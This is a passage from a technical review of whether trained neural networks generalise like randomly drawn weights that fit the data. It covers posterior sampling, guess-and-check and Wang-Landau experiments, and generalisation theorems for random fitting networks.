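Another objection is that counting can compare probabilities only for common functions. If SGD would reach a function with 50 errors only once in 10^20 runs, nobody can measure that frequency. This matters little for the main MNIST result, because functions missing from the posterior sample accounted for only 2.3% of SGD runs. It matters more for larger test sets, where no function recurs and researchers would have to assume that errors on different images are independent.

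Calculating the posterior with an infinitely wide network is a more serious weakness. The NNGP does not learn features, and a trained network with 1,024 units per layer may not learn many either if training stops at the first perfect fit. The match could then hold for wide networks in lazy training but fail for networks whose features change substantially. The two procedures also define a fit differently. SGD stopped when every training output had the right sign, but the posterior for squared error allowed a noise variance of only 0.002, which keeps outputs within roughly 0.045 of their targets.

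### Sampling the posterior of finite networks

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can approximate the posterior of a finite network without assuming infinite width. They move through weight space in random steps chosen so that, in the long run, the share of samples in each region matches its posterior probability. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum and small batches. They replaced the loss L with U(θ) = total training loss − log p(θ), so that the long-run density at T = 1 is the usual Bayesian posterior.

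Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR10 and for a network with convolutional and LSTM layers on film reviews. For both, averaged predictions from the T = 1 posterior were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Lowering T to below 1/10 improved ResNet-20's averaged predictions considerably, so that they beat SGD. The improvement from lowering T became known as the cold posterior effect.

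If posterior samples are worse than trained networks, SGD must contribute something that volume does not. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler for errors, but it passed their diagnostics and agreed with a more exact method on small networks. They suspected the prior, under which a typical random ResNet-20 assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. This preference for nearly constant functions is part of the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues credit for good generalisation. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the posterior samples' disadvantage, which grew with the network's depth and width.

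They also tested whether SGD benefits from its starting weights. They trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler for 500 passes through the data and then switched back to SGD. Accuracy returned to the level SGD had first reached. Either the advantage of SGD does not depend on the starting weights, or the sampler had not moved far enough from them to erase their influence.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues contradicted the main finding with a much larger computation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as a particle sliding over the landscape defined by U. Each slide starts with a random velocity and uses the whole training set at every step. At the end of each slide, HMC accepts or rejects the new position to correct for numerical error. On CIFAR10 each sample took about 70,000 steps, and the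 full run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior at T = 1 predicted better than SGD. They traced the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of training images. The effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code. Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of the three factors in its title.

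The cold posterior effect is only indirect evidence about the volume hypothesis. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the effect occurs only if the T = 1 posterior underfits. P_B(f|S) contains only functions that fit every training example, so an underfitting posterior is a poor substitute for it. Cooling improves the fit but also narrows the prior.

The most informative comparison between the posterior and training uses the average of 50 networks trained from different seeds. A posterior prediction averages over many networks, so if it differed from a single trained network's prediction, the difference could come from averaging rather than from the distributions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 and the share of images on which each method's top prediction matches HMC's. The HMC row compares one HMC run with two others.

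| Method | Accuracy | Match with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Match with HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC posterior | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On ordinary test images, the trained ensemble disagreed with HMC on 8.5% of images, not much more than the 6.0% on which HMC runs disagreed among themselves. This supports a rough version of the claim by Mingard and colleagues, on a ten-class task with finite-width networks. The gap was wider on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, where the trained networks were six percentage points more accurate than HMC. SGD therefore finds noticeably different functions from those sampled from the posterior, especially when judged on inputs unlike the training data.

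One likely reason is weight decay. Most weights in the HMC samples varied about as much as under the prior, which suggests that the data constrained them only weakly. SGD with weight decay shrinks such weights towards zero, whereas posterior samples keep their random spread. If this is the cause, the result is evidence more about weight decay than about random starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues also used a prior that differed from the initialisation prior. They tuned its variance on validation data and chose 1/5 for CIFAR10, although a wide range of values gave good results.

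HMC also may not have covered the whole posterior. About 91% of its predicted probabilities on CIFAR10 passed a standard convergence check, but some weights clearly differed between runs. A single run still produced varied predictions, which suggests one connected low-loss region contains many different functions.

Few researchers have the resources to repeat such a computation. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still treats HMC as the reference method but calls it highly impractical. Starting a sampler from networks that are already trained takes less computation. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tried this with two samplers on 30 tabular datasets. One improved the average predictive score of the trained ensembles by less than half a percent, and the other changed it by at most 1.1%, usually for the worse. The ensembles may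 already have been close to the posterior, or the samplers may have stayed near their starting points. For the second sampler, an extensive search found no settings that let it move without making the predictions worse.

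## Experiments with random weights that fit the data

Guess and check draws independent, exact samples from the posterior of a finite network. It doesn't assume infinite width or risk a sampler staying near its starting point, so its results should be the cleanest evidence on the volume hypothesis. However, researchers can run it only on tiny training sets, and two groups who ran it on much the same task reached opposite conclusions.

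### Guess and check on a few images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on LeNet, an early convolutional network, in a version with more than 10,000 weights. They used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 and drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The networks found this way generalised much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD, even though the same network can fit the training images and misclassify every test image.

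Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess-and-check only among networks with similar losses. The cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the other class. Once a ReLU network fits the data, scaling up its weights can make this loss arbitrarily small without changing any predicted label. The researchers therefore normalised the weights of each layer before computing the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by normalised loss. In their slides on the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses. With both methods, networks with lower losses were more accurate.

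They found that the method made little difference among fitting networks of equal normalised loss. But if most of the fitting volume has a high normalised loss and SGD reaches a low one, then SGD is not sampling by volume, and comparing networks within loss bins hides this.

Chiang and colleagues also tried two other gradient-free methods on larger training sets, of up to 1,000 images in ten classes. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy searches at random around the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, which shows that good generalisation doesn't require gradients. But the results are only weak evidence about the role of volume, because these methods improve a solution step by step and may have their own biases. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the slides.

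### Rescaled weights and the path of SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 LeNets to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the usual method, which scales each layer's weights according to its number of inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy stayed about the same, so it made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

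The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU network without threshold terms leaves its labels unchanged. This holds even for a single layer, since multiplying its weights by a positive number γ multiplies the output by γ:

f(W₁, …, γW_l, …, W_L, x) = γ f(W₁, …, W_l, …, W_L, x).

Each positive sum in that layer becomes γ times as large, each negative sum still becomes zero, and the later layers pass the factor on to the output. Uniform weights between −1 and 1 therefore give exactly the same distribution over classifications as uniform weights between −0.2 and 0.2.

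SGD follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on the scale of the weights. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + e^m), so an image with a large margin has almost no influence on the weights. In a network with five layers, multiplying all the weights by 5 multiplies every margin by 5^5 = 3,125. A margin of 0.01 becomes about 31, and the size of the slope falls from about 0.5 to about 3 × 10^−14. The gradient of the margin itself grows by a factor of 625, which is far too little to compensate. Yet the classification is no more robust than before, because a small change to the image can still flip its label.

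With large starting weights, SGD therefore nearly stops once the network classifies every training image correctly. With small ones, the loss per image is still close to its starting value of 0.69 at that point, and further training moves the decision boundary away from the images. Peleg and Hein say the SGD networks in the earlier experiment were, in effect, stopped early.

Rescaling one layer also changes SGD's path. Doubling a layer's weights doubles the gradient of the output with respect to every other layer's weights but leaves the gradient with respect to its own weights unchanged, so the other layers change faster and the doubled layer changes more slowly relative to its size.

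Uniform priors that differ only in the scale of each layer give every function the same P(f), and so the same posterior for any training set. SGD's error nevertheless fell from 16.4% to 3.7% when the scale changed. In the one-weight network, this corresponds to the basins of attraction changing size while the low-loss regions keep their share of the prior. P_B(f|S) alone therefore cannot determine P_OPT(f|S), although the two may agree under particular training conditions.

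### Comparing networks at equal loss

With proper starting weights, the normalised losses of SGD and guess-and-check networks were so different that comparing them within bins was almost impossible. Peleg and Hein found similar losses in one situation, after a single pass of SGD through the training set. The SGD networks were still more accurate on average within bins, so lower losses don't fully explain SGD's advantage.

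They also ran SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted every training image. Almost all of these improved, and they ended with losses and accuracies much like those from ordinary random starts. Cross-entropy loss therefore still slopes within the region of zero training error, and SGD keeps moving through that region towards larger margins. This makes the result depend a good deal on the stopping rule. Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs at the first perfect fit, and under that rule these networks would not have moved.

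Peleg and Hein also objected to how the earlier study normalised the loss. It divided the network's output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. These norms can grow with width even if the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, a layer that copies n inputs to n outputs has a Frobenius norm of √n, so making it four times as wide doubles the norm. A wide network may therefore appear to have a higher loss than a narrow one that separates the classes equally well.

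Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its steepest slope with respect to the input, measured over all training and test images. This ratio roughly indicates how far an image must move to cross the decision boundary. Among guess-and-check networks in the same bin of the original normalised loss, wider ones were more accurate, which Chiang and colleagues had taken as a sign that width enlarges the volume of good solutions. With the new normalisation, wider networks in the same loss bin were less accurate. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main findings on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

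### Width and depth

They varied the width and depth of a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet, and tested them on the digits 0 and 7 and on CIFAR10's birds and ships. For each method and training set size they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, then repeated the experiment on four different subsets of the images.

Wider networks generalised better under SGD in every case. Under guess and check, width made almost no difference, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR10. The share of the prior that fitted the training images also stayed the same. Extra width therefore seems to help by changing what SGD does, since it barely changes how well a typical solution generalises. Narrow networks also have solutions that generalise well. Peleg and Hein found some by training the narrowest networks on 400 images, but SGD did not reach such solutions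 when trained on a few dozen.

Depth had the opposite effect. Guess-and-check networks became less accurate with each additional layer, and SGD networks either became less accurate or stayed the same. Because the two methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, but they expect that depth can help both methods when there is more data.

Deeper networks also fitted the training images less often. Peleg and Hein read this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. Another possible reason is that extra layers push random ReLU networks towards constant functions, as the sampling studies showed, and a constant function cannot fit two classes. Peleg and Hein mention this possibility for very small training sets, where random networks sometimes fit less often than coin tosses would.

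### Why guess and check needs so many draws

If networks labelled images by tossing coins, P(S) would be 2^−n for n images in two classes, and 32 images would take 1/P(S), or about 4.3 billion, draws on average. Real networks usually need fewer because the ones that fit some of the images tend to get others right. Suppose a_k is the average accuracy on new images of random networks that fit k images. This is also the chance that such a network fits one more, so

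P(S) ≈ a₀ × a₁ × … × a_(n−1).

At an accuracy of 83%, each additional image raises the number of draws by about 20%. This is manageable for a while, but the increases compound, and tasks with ten classes start at an accuracy of about 10%, where each image multiplies the number of draws by about ten. In the networks that Pakman and colleagues studied, typical solutions were never more than about 77% accurate on MNIST, even with 600 training images. Their smallest network reached at most 75%, so going from 300 to 600 images would multiply the number of draws by at least 0.75^−300, or about 10^37. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10.

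### Wang-Landau sampling

Larger training sets require a method that can measure tiny volumes without waiting for a random draw to land in them. One such method is the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume is a count of settings. They used the algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

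The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings and makes pairs (A, Q) that it has visited often harder to enter again:

1. Set g(A, Q) = 1 for every pair, set all visit counts to zero, and set an update factor F to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise restore the old weights.
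4. Multiply g at the current pair by F and add one to its visit count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the least visited pair has, for example, at least 80% of the average count. Then reset the counts and replace F with √F.
6. Stop when F is extremely close to 1. Pakman and colleagues required a logarithm of at most 2^−17.

Suppose 1,000 settings fit the training set, of which 990 have a test accuracy of 80% and 10 have 95%. An ordinary random walk would spend 1% of its time in the smaller group. With the correct values of g, the walk always accepts a move from the larger group to the smaller one but accepts the reverse move with probability 10/990, so it spends half its time in each. If the estimate for the smaller group were too low, the walk would go there too often, and step 4 would raise the estimate. Early updates are crude because F is large, and later, smaller updates refine the estimates.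 The method gives ratios between volumes, which are enough to find the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit.

This takes a lot of computation because each step requires computing the accuracy on the whole training and test sets. Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each on its own graphics processor, and occasionally exchanged networks between windows. They also restricted the walks to networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies within a ten-percentage-point band around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours and almost a billion steps per walk.

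### Typical solutions that outperform trained ones

In the earliest Wang-Landau results, random solutions had higher test accuracy than trained ones. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to a small fully connected network that had to separate 40 points on spirals. Among solutions that fit the data, the most common test accuracy, by volume in weight space, was between 83% and 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for networks trained with Adam. Typical solutions were more accurate in deeper networks and less accurate in wider ones. Peleg and Hein's experiments found the opposite effect for depth.

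Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended the method to continuous weights and more tasks, including spirals, house prices, polymer properties, and images from MNIST and CIFAR10. They moved the weights using molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating particles under forces, and combined this with a smoothed estimate of the volume. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance of SGD-trained networks with the test performance that had the largest volume. The largest-volume networks generally did better than the trained ones. They call this a "high-entropy advantage", where entropy is the logarithm of volume.

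This advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues report that it disappeared in one of the examples once the network was wide enough. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that width may improve SGD but leave typical solutions about the same, which would close the gap.

The high-entropy advantage is good evidence for the volume explanation's claim that well-generalising solutions can fill most of the volume at low training loss, since otherwise typical solutions would not generalise so well. But it counts against the claim that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. If that were true, trained networks would on average generalise about as well as typical ones. In these experiments they generalised worse, so training must have favoured solutions with less volume.

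The same separation appears within a single training run in grokking, where a network first memorises its training set, with poor test accuracy, and begins to generalise only much later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to reach its equilibrium state. They found that gradient-based optimisers can trap a network in solutions that do not generalise. The high-entropy advantage was much larger than in the earlier tasks. A simple optimiser they built from the Wang-Landau method removed the delay in generalisation.

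*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises this work, noting that generalising solutions occupied a much larger volume than memorising ones and that the number of accessible states did not drop sharply between the two. Even so, the optimiser AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, stayed in low-volume solutions for a long time. The proposed explanation is that gradients become weak once the training loss has fallen, so the weights barely move. This is plausible, but volume measurements alone cannot test it because they don't measure how fast training moves.

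Typical and trained solutions can also differ greatly despite having equal test accuracy. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied addition modulo 67, where only the remainder after division by 67 counts, in a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 weights. The training set contained 2,244 of the 4,489 possible sums. They compared a network from the largest-volume region with one trained by AdamW, both with 100% test accuracy. They then trained each network to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train it on the original sums. Test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the high-volume network. The difference was smaller when the new examples followed an arithmetic rule. With addition under a different modulus, for example, the accuracies were about 97% and 100% respectively.

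The two networks had very different weights. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a weight matrix uses significantly. For the matrix that computes the attention layer's queries, it was about 2 in the AdamW network and 97 in the high-volume one. AdamW had therefore reached a very unusual point in weight space, though strong weight decay may have contributed to this. But both networks gave the right answer to every possible sum, so they computed the same function in the sense of P(f). The result is evidence that training does not sample weights by volume, but it leaves open whether training samples functions by volume.

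Zhang, Chan and colleagues fixed the overall size of the weights at a value from a "Goldilocks zone" that earlier researchers had identified as favourable to generalisation. They therefore measured volume as a share of that zone, which may differ considerably from its share of the usual initialisation prior.

### From 30 to 600 examples

Random solutions had looked poor in guess-and-check experiments but good in those using molecular dynamics. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, because the guess-and-check experiments had used at most 32 examples. They applied Wang-Landau sampling to three small convolutional networks with binary weights, using 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The base network had 75,958 weights, the deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one had about twice as many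 weights as the base. They also trained the same networks by gradient descent, using Adam and BinaryConnect, a method for learning binary weights.

For the base network on MNIST, the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data rose from 28.5% with 30 training images to 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Full-batch gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. As the training set grew, a random fitting network also became more likely to have an accuracy close to the most common one.

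The gap in percentage points shrinks as both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. The table therefore also gives the ratio of their error rates, calculated from the accuracies that Pakman and colleagues report.

| Data and network | Gap in points at 30, 300 and 600 images | Errors of random solutions relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
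| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random solutions caught up with gradient descent in both the gap in points and the ratio of errors. On MNIST, the gap shrank between 30 and 600 images, but the ratio rose for all three networks. With 600 images, a typical random solution for the base network made more than twice as many errors as gradient descent, and gradient descent did better with 300 images than random solutions did with 600. The claim that gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data is therefore well supported for Fashion-MNIST, but for MNIST the support depends on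 the measure.

Even the gap in points did not always shrink. For the deeper network on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 between 300 and 600 images, although the trained accuracies varied by about five points between runs, which is enough to account for the rise. With small batches instead of full-batch gradient descent, the gap grew slightly over the same range in three of the six cases. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead for every network, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

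The result is limited evidence about ordinary networks because it comes from networks with binary weights. Binary weights have no scale, so the main effect Peleg and Hein identified cannot arise in the same form, and BinaryConnect differs from SGD on continuous weights. Pakman and colleagues present binary networks as a setting where they could measure volume directly, and leave continuous weights to future work.

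Pakman and colleagues' results on width also conflict with Peleg and Hein's. Doubling the width improved typical solutions by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect using guess and check. The effect of depth was mixed. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets. That seems reasonable given how small the effects are, but it means the experiments so far don't establish a general rule about width or depth.

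### Whether data size explains the disagreement

The absolute number of training examples cannot fully explain why typical solutions did well in some experiments and worse than gradient descent in others. Pakman and colleagues describe the molecular dynamics experiments by Yang and colleagues as having plenty of data, but these used only 40 training points for the spirals and 250 images for MNIST. Typical solutions did well there, whereas Pakman and colleagues still found a clear advantage for gradient descent with 300 to 600 examples.

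The number of examples per weight is a better candidate. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had 362 weights and about 0.7 images per weight, whereas the base network of Pakman and colleagues had at most about 0.008. A network with little spare capacity has fewer ways to fit the training data but generalise badly. But the transformer that learned modular addition had about 0.01 examples per weight, and its typical solutions generalised perfectly, at least at the chosen weight size. Its task has an exact rule, unlike classifying photographs of clothes. How well typical solutions generalise probably depends on both the amount of data and how well the task suits the architecture.

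The function-counting experiments partly fit the data-size account. On odd and even digits, the posterior and the trained networks agreed more closely with 10,000 training images than with 1,000, in line with Pakman and colleagues' trend. The small Boolean network fits less well. Guess and check roughly matched SGD there with only 32 training inputs, whereas on images it fell far behind with about that many. However, the Boolean targets were simple, the 32 inputs made up a quarter of all possible inputs, and SGD stopped at the first perfect fit. Any of these could matter more than the number of examples.

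### Correct class or correct output

The experiments also differ in what counts as fitting the data. Guess and check requires only the right label on every training image. Louis (2025), a co-author of the function-counting study, gives the same condition in lecture slides. The main posterior calculation for MNIST instead required outputs very close to −1 or 1. If a network outputs 0.01 for a training image labelled 1, it classifies the image correctly, which is enough for guess and check but not for the posterior calculation.

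A case with one training image and one test image, both of class +1, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the outputs of a random network have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two images. If the only requirement is that the training output be positive, the probability that the test output is also positive is

½ + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 80%.

If the training output must equal 1, the test output is normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so it is positive with probability about 91%. The stricter condition halves the error rate by excluding networks that only just classify the training image correctly.

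This could explain much of the disagreement. Random solutions performed well in the infinite-width calculation with outputs of −1 and 1, in the comparisons of Chiang and colleagues at equal normalised loss, and in those of Yang and colleagues at low training loss. All of these conditions exclude many networks with small margins. Random solutions performed poorly in the work of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues, who required only the correct class. The Boolean experiment is an exception, because it also required only the correct class but found rough agreement with SGD. Theorists also treat the two conditions as separate problems. For example, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) derives one set of guarantees for random networks that fit the data within a tolerance and another for those that predict the correct classes.

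Mingard and colleagues also required only the correct sign in their cross-entropy experiments, but those experiments cannot settle the matter. If poor functions that never appeared in their samples held a large share of the posterior probability, rescaling the estimated probabilities would have hidden it. A more decisive test would apply both conditions to the same finite network and images, and compare each with SGD under a fixed stopping rule.

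Whether the stricter condition favours good solutions depends on the scale of the prior. If the random outputs in the example had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, a training output of 1 would be unusually small, and the probability of a positive test output would be only 55%. Requiring just the correct sign would still give 80%. For a ReLU network without threshold terms, the scale of the starting weights therefore has no effect on the posterior if fitting means predicting the correct class, but can change it considerably if fitting means producing a particular output.

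## Theorems about random weights that fit the data

Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets, but mathematicians can prove how well its solutions would generalise on larger ones. Random weights that fit the data generalise well if a much smaller network could compute the target function. In other settings, they do no better than random weights that were never checked against the data.

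### From draws to training examples

Suppose a function gives the wrong label on more than a share ε of all inputs. The probability that it still fits n independent training examples is below (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Now take a list of H functions, written down before anyone sees the training data. The probability that at least one bad function on the list fits is at most H e^(−εn), and this falls below δ once

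n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits the data has an error of at most ε. The bound depends on H only through its logarithm, so the list can be very large.

Guess and check has no fixed list, but the target function limits how long it runs. Let p be the probability that a random network agrees with the target on every input that can occur. Such a network fits any training set, so guess and check stops at the latest when it first draws one, which takes 1/p draws on average. The draws themselves do not depend on the training data, so they can play the part of a list of about 1/p functions written down in advance. The length of this list is random, but the first ln(2/δ)/p draws include the target with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and the extra factor enters only through its logarithm. Buzaglo and colleagues worked out the details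 for p < 1/2 and δ < 1/5. Guess and check has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n is larger than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

If p is 2^−100, guess and check could need about 10^30 draws, but ln(1/p) is only about 69. For an error below 5% with 95% probability, the formula gives (69.3 + 11.1)/0.05, or about 1,600 examples. Halving p would add only 14 examples.

Replacing the 3 in the formula with a 6 bounds the share of the fitting volume taken up by networks that generalise badly. With the same p and 5,000 examples, networks with an error of 5% or more make up less than 2 × 10^−13 of the fitting volume for all but a similarly tiny fraction of training sets. The volume hypothesis is therefore a theorem for targets with a large enough p, at least in the form that makes no claim about training.

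These results assume that a random network can match the target exactly. If even the best available match makes some errors, the bound from Buzaglo and colleagues requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the example above, that means about 16,000 examples, and they guarantee only that the error is at most 10 percentage points above that of the best match.

### Copies of a small network inside a large one

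The complexity bound on P(f) is an upper bound on p, but these theorems require a lower bound, which their proofs obtain by counting redundant weight settings.

Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate the idea with computer programs written as strings of C random bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END". A program of 100 bits, including its "END", leaves the other C − 100 bits free, so at least one string in 2^100 runs this program, however large C is. If the strings instead had to stop at "END", with all valid strings equally likely and each computing a different function, short programs would have no advantage. The number of examples needed would then depend on the maximum string length, not on the length of the target program.

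In a neural network, units that do not affect the output are like the bits after "END". Suppose a small network, called the teacher, computes the target, and a larger network has the same number of layers, L. Layer l has d*_l units in the teacher and d_l in the large network, where l = 0 is the input. Every weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. To embed the teacher, choose d*_l units in each layer and give them the teacher's weights. Then set every weight from an extra unit into a chosen unit to zero. The incoming weights of the extra units are then free. This fixes d_(l−1) weights and one threshold term for each chosen unit, so

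p ≥ Q^(−K), where K = Σ_l d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1).

The count is conservative, since it ignores copies in other positions and all other ways to compute the same function.

Some networks also multiply each unit's sum by an adjustable scale. Setting an extra unit's scale and threshold term to zero then switches it off, provided that the activation function maps zero to zero, and all its other weights are free. This reduces K to

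K = Σ_l (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

For example, suppose both networks have 100 inputs, two hidden layers and one output, with 10 units per hidden layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the large network. Each weight has four possible values. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an error below 5% with 95% probability.

| What fits the data | Weights fixed or counted | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
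| Any network of the teacher's size | 1,131 | 31,000 |
| Random large network with scales | 5,112 | 142,000 |
| Random large network without scales | 12,021 | 334,000 |
| Any large network | 1,103,001 | 31 million |

The guarantees for random large networks hold even with fewer training examples than weights, because randomly drawing a network from those that fit the data rarely yields one that only memorises the examples.

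Real tasks may not have small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of standard image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match ResNet50, which has an error of about 25%, the teacher could have at most about 159,000 weights. It would also have to label every photograph correctly, which no known network does.

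### Training labels that contain errors

If some training labels are wrong, the teacher no longer fits the data, and any network that does must reproduce the errors. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to this case for networks whose weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1.

Their proof embeds a network with two parts. One part computes the teacher's label and the other records which training labels are wrong, and the last layers reverse the teacher's label wherever the record requires it. If a share ε* of the labels is wrong, the record takes about nH(ε*) weights, where

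H(ε*) = −ε* log₂ ε* − (1 − ε*) log₂(1 − ε*)

is the number of bits per example needed to list the errors. For ε* = 10%, this is 0.47 bits. The probability that a random network fits is then at least about 2^(−0.47n), apart from a cost for switching off extra units. The finite-list argument would limit the error to about 0.47 × ln 2, or 33%. Harel and colleagues used a sharper argument, based on how much information a fitting network must contain about its training set. It gives a limit of 28% for any pattern of wrong labels. If the errors are independent of the inputs, the average error approaches

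2ε*(1 − ε*),

which is 18%.

This 18% is the rate of disagreement with test labels, which are themselves wrong 10% of the time. A network that differs from the teacher on 10% of new inputs, independently of the label noise, would have this error, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Random fitting networks therefore err on new inputs about as often as the training labels were wrong. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the error is above the best possible 10% but far below that of guessing. The limit is also a lower bound, so even with enough data a typical random solution does not average out the noise.

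The theorem requires at least 16 layers and widths above roughly n^(3/4). Its margin of error grows with the square root of the ratio of units to n. With n = 10^8 and 16 layers of n^(3/4) = 10^6 units each, this square root is 0.4, before constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore describes a trend for very large training sets and gives no useful guarantee at ordinary sizes.

### Continuous weights and deep ReLU networks

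With continuous weights, the probability of drawing the teacher's exact weights is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues covered this case only for two-layer networks, and they assumed that every training input is at least some minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's units change their response. For normally distributed inputs, this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

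Madhow and Wang proved a result for ReLU networks of any depth with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. Let w and d be the width and depth of a small network that stays within τ/2 of the target on all inputs, and W and D the width and depth of the large one, with W > w and D ≥ d. The random weights must bring the output within τ of the correct value on all n training examples. The probability that the output on a new input is off by more than τ is then, with high probability, at most of order

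wdWD / n,

apart from logarithms and a constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof replaces exact copies with a region of approximate ones, which Madhow and Wang call deep lifts. Each copied weight may vary within an interval of length ρ around the teacher's value. The extra units get strongly negative threshold terms, close to −M, and very small weights from the copied units. Their sums are therefore always negative, so their ReLUs output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. Only about w incoming weights per unit are restricted, so a network with W units in each of D layers has about wWD restricted weights out of about W²D in total.

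Each restricted weight reduces the volume by a factor of roughly ρ/M, so ln(1/p) is about wWD × ln(M/ρ). The remaining factor, d, comes from ρ, which may have to shrink exponentially with the teacher's depth because small changes to the weights can grow exponentially from layer to layer. In that case, ln(M/ρ) grows in proportion to d. Teachers that are less sensitive to such changes give better bounds.

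With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound holds for every small network that approximates the target, so the best of them sets the rate even if it is unknown. For targets that are averages of many ReLU units, Madhow and Wang found that random networks that fit the data, with fixed width and suitable depth, learn at the fastest rate known for any method with noiseless data, up to logarithmic factors.

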